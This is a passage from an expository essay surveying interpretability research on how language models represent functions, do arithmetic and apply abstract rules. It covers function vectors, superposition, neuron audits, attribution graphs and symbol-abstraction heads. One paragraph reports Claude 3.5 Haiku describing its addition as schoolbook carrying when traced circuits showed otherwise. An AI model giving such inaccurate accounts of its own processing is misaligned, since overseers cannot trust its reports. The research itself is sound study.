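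The vector might instead raise the probability of every word of the right type, with the rest of the model selecting the correct one. To test this, Todd and colleagues converted the vectors directly into token scores, as the model does after its last layer. The top tokens for the capitals vector were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. For antonyms, they included "lesser", "wrong" and "negate", which suggest reversal but don't look like a list of possible answers. The researchers then built substitute vectors that gave the same scores to the top 100 tokens. The substitute for capitals still reached 58.1% accuracy, which suggests that much of the original vector's effect may come from favouring names of capitals. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the substitute.

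Matching the scores of all 50,000 or so tokens brought antonyms back to 39.6% but left capitals at only 29.0%. The recovery for antonyms is hard to interpret, because a vector that reproduces so many scores can't differ much from the original. The results for the top 100 tokens are better evidence that a function vector contains more than a list of likely outputs.

The vector's effect drops to nearly zero when it is added later than about two thirds of the way through the network. If it contained the finished answer, or a shift towards it, adding it near the end should work as well as adding it earlier. Evidently, later layers have to process the vector to produce the answer. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation without performing it, and compare it to a function reference in programming, which lets one part of a program call a function without containing its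 code.

This supports an important part of Chollet's picture, since the model can represent which function to apply separately from the word it applies to. But the evidence is limited to functions the model already has. Todd and colleagues chose tasks that the models could do from examples, and a vector that refers to a function works only if the model has that function. Extracting a vector for "capital of" therefore does not show whether the model could assemble a procedure that was missing from its training data.

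### Adding vectors to combine tasks

Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors could be combined. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might copy the first item, copy the last item, or name the capital of the first. They used the vectors for these three tasks to construct one for a fourth, naming the capital of the last country:

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

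The subtraction should cancel "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". This applies the word-vector arithmetic of "king − man + woman ≈ queen" to functions.

The researchers compared the accuracy of each sum with that of a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task, and with the model's accuracy when it saw ten examples. This time, they counted all test items, including those the model got wrong when given examples. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the eight combinations.

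| Applied to the last item | GPT-J: ten examples | GPT-J: extracted vector | GPT-J: sum | Llama 2 70B: ten examples | Llama 2 70B: extracted vector | Llama 2 70B: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32 | 15 | 60 | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| Capitalise | 91 | 64 | 76 | 99 | 93 | 95 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 | 98 | 93 | 94 |
| Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 | 98 | 69 | 69 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 | 67 | 43 | 47 |
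| French translation | 45 | 16 | 6 | 84 | 13 | 17 |

In the largest model, the sum did at least as well as the extracted vector on all eight tasks. Both did equally poorly on French, so the addition didn't cause that poor result. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, though, the sum did much worse than the extracted vector on some tasks, scoring 37% against 73% for capitals and 12% against 32% for French.

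These combinations are fairly simple. One part selects a word from the list and the other transforms it, and Todd and colleagues suggest that separate mechanisms may handle the two. Selecting the last item resembles logical behaviour because the rule depends only on position, not on what the item is. But these combinations don't involve chaining, where one transformation operates on the result of another.

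*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) tested a case closer to this, using vectors that were trained instead of taken from the model's own activity. One vector made the model give antonyms, and another made it translate English into French. Their sum was meant to make the model turn an English word into its French opposite, for example "cold" into "chaud". The sum did worse than vectors trained on ten examples of the combined task, but was still competitive with them.

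Even a perfect result on that task would not establish that sums can express composition in general. The order of the steps hardly matters there, since one can find the opposite of "cold" and translate it, or translate "cold" and find the opposite of "froid". With numbers, order often matters. Doubling 3 and then adding 1 gives 7, while adding 1 first gives 8. The sum of a "double" vector and an "add one" vector is the same either way, so something else in the model, such as the order of the layers that carry out the steps, would have to determine which comes first.

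*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered a language model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. He also trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. He set out to find such vectors, and those a model forms by itself may behave better, but he replies that nobody has a good definition of a natural vector and that averages of a model's activity are odd objects too. The earlier successes with lists and capitals still stand, but the success of one sum is weak evidence that another will work, and a vector that triggers a task need not otherwise resemble it.

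Other researchers add changes to the parameters themselves. They train a model on a task and subtract the old parameters from the new ones. The difference is also called a task vector. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) tested whether the effect of adding two such differences equals the sum of their separate effects. For one merged model, the discrepancy was 6.9 points on programming prompts and disappeared on mathematics prompts. When the same programming prompts used the training template, the discrepancy fell to 0.3 points, but it was 12.5 points with an unfamiliar chat template. Whether two skills combine without interfering can therefore depend on how the user formats the request.

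### Negation and changes of format

Most function vector experiments use tasks with a one-word answer. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) studied negation, which is closer to logic. To understand "I do not call customer service often", a reader has to find the negating word, "not", and its scope, the part of the sentence it affects, which here is "call customer service often". Yanaka and Yamamoto tested GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B on sentences whose combinations of words did not appear in the examples.

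With ten examples, the two models found the negating word in 62.0% and 64.3% of sentences, slightly below a simple baseline's 64.7%. Their accuracy in identifying the negation's scope, meaning the words it affects, depended heavily on the answer format. Qwen3-4B got 76.0% right when it wrote out the affected words, but 32.6% when it had to give only the last of them. Both models scored zero when they had to mark every token with a 0 or a 1.

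Yanaka and Yamamoto then extracted function vectors and task vectors, and tested them on sentences that each model had answered correctly when given examples. At the best layers, the vectors for finding the negating word reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, while those for scope reached between 0% and 50%. A single vector may be poorly suited to triggering answers several words long, but that can't be the whole explanation, because answering with only the last word of the scope also worked badly in GPT-J. The models may have no compact signal for scope, or they may represent it in a form these methods miss.

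Task vectors worked better than function vectors on scope. The researchers suggest this is because a task vector replaces the activity at a position, which can overwrite results from earlier layers, whereas a function vector is added to the activity and leaves those results in place.

A rule that applies by its form should also still apply when the wording changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the heads that patching selects with heads whose outputs for a concept stay similar across formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two sets were in similar layers, but their top 20 heads had almost no overlap. Patching from one format to the other still picked out the original causal heads. So in these models, the heads that represent a concept most independently of format are mostly not the ones that trigger the task. This is modest evidence against the idea that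 models store a clean library of abstract functions, although the results with 20 layouts show that a function vector can work outside its original format.

### Many concepts in few neurons

Since function vectors only trigger a computation, the functions themselves must be elsewhere in the model's parameters. It is hard to identify which neurons implement a function such as "country to capital", because individual neurons often respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

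The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a pattern of activity across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example with three neurons, in which 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With 512 neurons, there are 130,816 such pairs. The drawback is interference. If a text mentions both a cat and a chair, all three neurons are active, so the network could wrongly detect bread.

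Interference stays manageable when few concepts are active at once. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 1/64. If 100 other concepts are active at full strength, their overlaps with a given direction partly cancel and add up to roughly √100/64, or 0.16, which is small compared with the value of 1 when that direction's own concept is present. With 4,096 other concepts active, the interference would also be about 1.

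If concepts do overlap like this, researchers need a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do so. It learns a large collection of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each vector of activity x as a sum of a few of them, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Training minimises

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing x. The second pushes most of the strengths fᵢ to zero, so that each direction has to stand for something specific. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate a direction and test what happens when they strengthen or remove it. These causal tests are essential because autoencoders can find directions that seem meaningful even in networks with random parameters.

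### The return to single neurons

By late 2026, several researchers were arguing that the field had given up on neurons too early. In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reported preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron can add its fixed pattern to the stream or subtract it, and he judged these two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and more modern models, and stresses that the exact percentage depends on what counts as a single job.

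Cammarata explains many odd combinations within a neuron as having grown from a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with a few changes to its design. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. They did not pack unrelated things into one neuron. This fits the argument from compression well, since a network short of space saves it by treating similar things alike.

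*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treats each neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, and finds that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

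Other studies found that fairly few neurons matter at any moment. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have multiple, unrelated functions.

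A small share of a large model can still be a lot of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear job, the whole computation may be far too large for anyone to read as a program.

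Superposition may also occur in one part of a model and be rare in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Groups of neurons may be a better unit of analysis than either single neurons or learned directions. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) found groups that steered models better than sparse autoencoders did, and some combinations of neurons recurred across related concepts.

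This evidence suggests that stored programs overlap more than the separate entries of a database would. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. The "John" neuron contributes to at least two facts, and presumably many more. A stored function such as "country to capital" may therefore be a reliable pattern of joint activity among neurons that also serve other functions, with no clear boundary. Chollet's estimate of millions of vector programs would be hard to check, because nobody has a rule for where one program ends and the next begins. A full inventory of a model's parts may also be some way off. Producing one was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team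 has shifted substantially towards work with nearer-term uses in safety.

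## How models do arithmetic internally

Addition follows a short rule, unlike the mapping from countries to capitals, which a model can do little except memorize. Researchers can therefore compare how a model adds with a procedure they know to be correct. Most studies use sums that a model answers in a single pass, without writing any steps, and numbers small enough to be single tokens. A large model's training data probably includes nearly all of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, so a correct answer to 36 + 59 is not evidence that the model uses a rule.

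### Partial rules that add up

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations, and used patching to find the components that affected the answer. In the smaller Llama, three attention heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number, respectively, to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position.

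To check that they had found the important parts, the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average over many arithmetic prompts. The circuit alone preserved 96% of the correct answer's score, on a scale where the intact model gets 100% and a model with every component averaged out gets 0%. Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep the score high.

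Each of these neurons responds to some pattern in the numbers, and many directly raise the scores of answers that fit. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to results that are multiples of 8, to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, or to two identical numbers. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

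A simplified example, 226 − 68, shows how partial rules can together identify an answer even if no single neuron computes it. Suppose some neurons add a point to every number from 150 to 180, others to even numbers, others to numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and others to numbers with a 5 in the tens place. The correct answer, 158, gets four points, and no other number gets more than three.

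Ablation supported this account. When the researchers disabled all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger fall than on other problems. The model still got many of them right, presumably because the remaining heuristics also made the correct answer more likely. The researchers then disabled neurons whose heuristics applied to each individual problem, which reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons with irrelevant heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

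Llama 3 8B can't be using a separate neuron for every sum, because there are 90,601 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 300 and only 3,200 important neurons for addition. It also makes mistakes that a perfectly executed algorithm wouldn't, getting 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. On average, the problems it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons than those it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

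Nikankin and colleagues also checked when the heuristics appeared, using published copies of Pythia from different stages of training. The heuristics accumulated gradually from the earliest stage at which the model was good at arithmetic. The researchers found no sign of a late switch from one mechanism to another like the one seen in the small models that grokked.

One weakness of the study is that the researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves, from patterns they could recognise. A neuron that fits one of these types might also be part of a more systematic procedure that is hard to detect by examining neurons one at a time.

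### Tracing 36 + 59

Ablating neurons across many problems shows which ones matter, but not how the model computes a particular answer. To show this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from a single prompt to a single output token.

They begin by training a second network to imitate the model's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rewriting a layer's activity it learns to reproduce what the neurons compute from their input. Its units are called features. The researchers then run the original model on a prompt and record which tokens each attention head attends to. They hold this attention fixed and add correction terms, called error nodes, wherever the imitation differs from the original. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

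influence = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

The total input to a feature is the sum of these influences. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers discard the weak ones, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. They also group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the imitation, they test their main conclusions from it by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

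Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. For 36 + 59, one path in the graph estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit. On the size path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. A path of intermediate precision also contributes.

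This differs from the schoolbook method, in which 6 + 9 makes 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens. The model seems to need no separate carrying step, because its estimate of the total already reflects the size of both numbers.

Interventions largely confirmed that the paths are separate. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path weakened but the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But reversing "ends in 9" produced 91, where the same reasoning would predict 92, so the researchers caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

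The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. Let p(a) be the contribution of the first number and q(b) that of the second, and set the threshold at zero. To be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the feature needs

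p(1) + q(4) > 0 and p(2) + q(3) > 0.

Adding these two inequalities gives p(1) + q(3) + p(2) + q(4) > 0, so p(1) + q(3) or p(2) + q(4) must be positive. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model needs intermediate features that respond to narrower combinations before it can represent the sum in general.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as for the bare sum, so the explanation did not match the mechanism. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no description of its own circuits. The explanation also came after the answer, so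 it could not have helped produce the answer, whereas a chain of thought written beforehand might have.

Attribution graphs have large gaps. Because attention stays fixed, they show what information the heads moved but not why. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features that mark an option as correct, but left out how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In a smaller test model, the imitation without error nodes agreed with the original on the next token only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The evidence is better for addition than for most of these examples, because the researchers could also plot how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of numbers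 below 100.

### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers below 100. They found that nine quantities capture most of what the models use about a number a when adding. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

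Each pair gives a position on a dial that turns once every T numbers. The T = 10 dial indicates the last digit, and the T = 2 dial indicates whether the number is odd or even. A dial combined with a straight line traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole representation a generalised helix.

They propose that the models add by turning these dials, much as the small transformer trained on modular addition did. To add 36 and 59, the dial with T = 10 turns by 36, which takes it to 6, and then by 59, which takes it to 5. The dial with T = 100 ends at 95, as it would for a sum of 195, but the straight-line part can distinguish the two sums.

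To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number, then patched in a helix fitted to the original number. At the most effective layer, this raised the original answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching in the model's real activity. Nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

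The researchers also traced the computation through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later neurons convert it into scores for possible answers. However, the researchers could not isolate the step that does the addition, in which neurons combine two helices into one. The account also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, although Llama was the most accurate at the task, at 98.0% compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia. The researchers think Llama may use additional methods.

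Dials may be useful because a model's internal vectors are imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers below 100, and it fit closely (R² = 0.997). But when they simulated addition by adding positions along this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. Small errors in position can shift the result to a neighbouring number, and the dials provide independent information about which number is correct.

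Ameisen and colleagues see the helix account as complementary to their own, because a dial with a short period gives precise information about the last digit and one with a long period gives the number's rough size. But some of the important features they found, such as those for sums that start with 9, do not correspond to dials.

### Separate circuits for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) argues for a third account, closer to the method taught in school, in which models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. This is more surprising in models such as Llama 3, which represent 347 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

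Baeumel and colleagues searched for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both have 7 + 1 in the units column, so a units neuron should respond similarly to both. The researchers then swapped the activity of one column's neurons between two sums. The sum 347 + 231 gives 578, and 261 + 512 gives 773. If the units neurons receive their activity from the second sum while the model works on the first, only the last digit of the answer should change, giving 573.

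In Llama 3 8B, swaps of this kind produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of additions in the units column, 33% in the tens and 68.5% in the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When a swap changed the probabilities, most of the increase usually went to the intended answer. This is good evidence that the columns are partly independent, but the groups of neurons are large. In the 8B model, neurons belonging to one of the three groups made up about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers, compared with the 1.5% per layer that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

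The main experiments also left out carrying. About 70% of random three-digit additions need a carry from the units or the tens. In a follow-up experiment, Baeumel and colleagues took units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and inserted it into 347 + 231. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the units neurons had supplied the digit 2 without the carry, which the model presumably handles somewhere else.

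Models carry information about carries in their internal vectors. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied sums of several numbers and found that these vectors cluster by the digit of the answer. Within each cluster, they separate by the carry from the previous column, and errors concentrate in the regions between clusters. However, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work had used probes to detect carries but had not shown that they affect the answer. Because carrying is essential to the standard method of addition, the paper questions whether models rely on the addition circuits found so far.

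Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of the digit circuits. They examined the most selective neurons in Llama 3 8B and found, for example, one in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. If so, Nikankin and colleagues identified real components but missed how they fit together. The comparison was small and qualitative, so this reading is plausible but not established.

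### Symbols, words and code

If a model has learned addition as a rule, the same mechanism should work however the problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers presented the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons that mattered most in each format.

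The three rankings agreed most on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less further down. In the largest model, performance on addition and subtraction stayed nearly intact when the researchers held all later-layer neurons at their average activation except those shared by all three formats. Disabling the shared neurons quickly reduced performance, while disabling random sets of the same size had little effect. The researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact throughout, so these tests concern only the final stage of the calculation.

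Naganna and colleagues then looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. However, the copied activity may already contain the correct answer, which weakens this conclusion. The result shows that the rest of the model can use that activity whatever the format, but it doesn't explain why the failed run went wrong.

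On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, though most of the types overlapped. Accuracy also differed between formats despite the shared neurons. The largest model got 96.9% of the same 2,520 multiplications right when they were written as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems, so something before the final stage evidently depends on the wording.

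Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses its addition features in less obvious places. The "6 plus 9" feature is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. Because of when the journal was founded, the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. In a prompt containing the calculation (4 + 5) × 3, the addition features supplied 9 as an intermediate result for the multiplication. So the output of one stored function can serve as the input to another, at least in a calculation this short.

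*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama uses ordinary addition for days, months and hours. To find the month six months after August, the proposed procedure converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, subtracts 12 and converts 2 back to February. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B uses dials with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None of these matches the 7 days of a week or the 12 months of a year, which suggests that the model converts the problem into ordinary addition instead of using a separate mechanism for each cycle. The paper argues that a general circuit like this is a reason to trust the model on unseen cases, provided that the model keeps using it.

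### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

The heuristic, dial and digit accounts may often describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the dial with T = 5 responds to numbers with a particular remainder after division by 5, so on its own it would look like a remainder heuristic. Similarly, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 could be a heuristic or part of a circuit for the hundreds digit.

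A method can be an algorithm even if its parts are simple or memorised. The schoolbook method of addition relies on a memorised table of 100 single-digit sums, and it is an algorithm because its steps combine to give the correct sum for every pair of numbers. The two main paths in Claude could meet the same standard. If the last digit is right and the estimate of the total is always off by less than 5, choosing the nearest number with that last digit always gives the correct sum. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. Whether this combination of partial rules is an exact algorithm or an unreliable shortcut therefore depends on how accurate the estimates are.

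By this standard, Llama 3 8B, which gets 97% of additions up to 300 right, has something close to an algorithm for a limited range, though it sometimes executes it wrongly. This accuracy is little evidence of how it would do on longer numbers, because a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 covers only that interval, whereas the rule for carrying is the same in every column.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. If the model sometimes forgot to carry, its answers would be 10 too low mainly when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but the researchers found no significant tendency to do this. They attribute the errors to the final step, because GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10. However, the answer could also be off by 10 if the model estimated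 the total poorly but got the last digit right, or if it got only the tens digit wrong. The errors are therefore evidence against forgotten carries, but they don't show which of the other explanations is correct.

Interventions could better distinguish adding by turning dials from using a loose collection of heuristics. If a model turns dials, moving the first number one step along its helix should increase the answer by one for every pair, including when the number moves from 39 to 40. If it relies on heuristics, the same change should work for some pairs and fail for others. In the carrying experiment, Llama 3 8B favoured 572 over 582. This fits separate digit circuits better than a rough estimate centred on 578, which would slightly favour 582 because it is four away rather than six. However, the difference in distance is small, and Claude may work differently from Llama.

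Arithmetic on long numbers is harder because a model has to write the answer over several tokens. If it writes from left to right, its first digits may depend on carries from columns it has not yet reached. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) measured how accuracy changed as the numbers got longer. The accuracy of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek fit a formula that assumes a model uses the same method at every length. Gemini Pro's errors were erratic and did not fit the formula. But when the prompt made it split the numbers into digits and write out every step of a set procedure, its accuracy fit too. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro otherwise switches between methods depending on the length of the numbers. This inference is based only on the model's answers, but if it is correct, the prompt can affect whether a model follows an explicit algorithm or uses a less regular mixture of methods.

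## How models apply abstract rules and chain facts internally

The circuits for addition respond to particular numbers, but a rule of logic has to work for any content. To apply "if P, then Q" to a sentence about salmon, a model has to represent P without tying it to salmon and keep track of which words stand for P and which for Q. Researchers have found good evidence of both abilities inside large models, at least on simple tasks. Models are less reliable at chaining steps without writing them down, though the newest ones do it much better than those of 2024.

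### From tokens to variables and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied the kind of pattern task that Li and Webb later gave to small models. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. A typical prompt contained two complete examples, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and the start of a third, "ks ixe". Both examples follow the pattern ABA, so the next token should be "ks". The tokens were chosen at random, so the model could not have learned from its training text which ones go together. The model got 95% of these prompts right.

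Three kinds of attention head handle the task in turn. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" act at the third token of each example. At the second "iac", such a head finds the matching token at the start of the same example. It copies forward mostly the position of the match (first in this example) and much less the identity of the token. The same happens at the second "ptest", so both third tokens now carry the same label, A, although they have nothing else in common.

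In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third token of both complete examples, pick up its label, A, and predict that label for the next token. "Retrieval heads" in later layers then use the label to find the token itself. They attend to the token that plays the role of A in the unfinished example, which is "ks", and copy it to the output.

The main causal test relied on a second prompt with the same tokens in a different order: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". This prompt follows the pattern ABB, but its correct answer is also "ks", and its third tokens are the same as before. Yang and colleagues patched activity from this prompt into the first one. If a component carries only the token itself, the patch should change nothing. If it carries the label, the model should now treat "ks ixe" as the start of an ABB pattern and answer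 "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both original prompts. They measured how far each patch moved the model in that direction:

effect = [score(ixe) − score(ks)] after patching − [score(ixe) − score(ks)] before

Across 200 prompts, the effect appeared in early layers at the third tokens and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the account predicts. Another test, which kept the rule the same but swapped the last two tokens, identified later heads that carry the token itself. Yang and colleagues counted a head only if its effect was so large that chance would produce any such head in the whole model less than 5% of the time.

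They then ablated the heads, starting with those that had the largest effects. For all three kinds, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead ablated the heads with the smallest effects from the same layers, they had to ablate almost every head in the model to cause the same drop.

The labels are mostly abstract. A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the first two kinds of head was over 98% accurate on prompts made of entirely different tokens. But those outputs also contained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information might help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others, though they did not test this.

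The second-stage heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Across the model's heads, the two measures had a correlation of 0.86, compared with only 0.11 for the correlation with ordinary induction heads, which complete a repeated phrase such as "the cat sat". So the signal that determines which function a model applies can also be a prediction about a variable. This brings Chollet's picture of selecting a stored program closer to the view that models manipulate symbols, because selecting the program here amounts to working out which role comes next.

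Yang and colleagues looked for the same heads in 12 other models. The Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models had all three kinds and solved the task almost perfectly after ten examples. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in analogies between strings of letters and between words. In the word analogies, though, different relations often depended on different heads. The models seem to reuse the same three stages with different heads, which is less general than a single mechanism for handling symbols.

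The mechanism also seems to be present before a model has seen enough examples to use it well. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) traced the three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples. The causal contribution of individual heads increased as much as eightfold between one example and ten. Patching activity between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. A prompt with no examples doesn't indicate which rule to follow, so the patch must have supplied the rule, but the rest of the model could evidently apply it.

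### Binding words to roles

A model that processes sentences faces a related difficulty, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem. If it represented "cats chase dogs" by adding a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, because the order of addition doesn't matter. McCoy and colleagues tested whether models use a method for solving this problem that Paul Smolensky, a co-author of the study, introduced in 1987. The method treats a sentence as a set of fillers, such as "cats", each paired with a role, such as subject.

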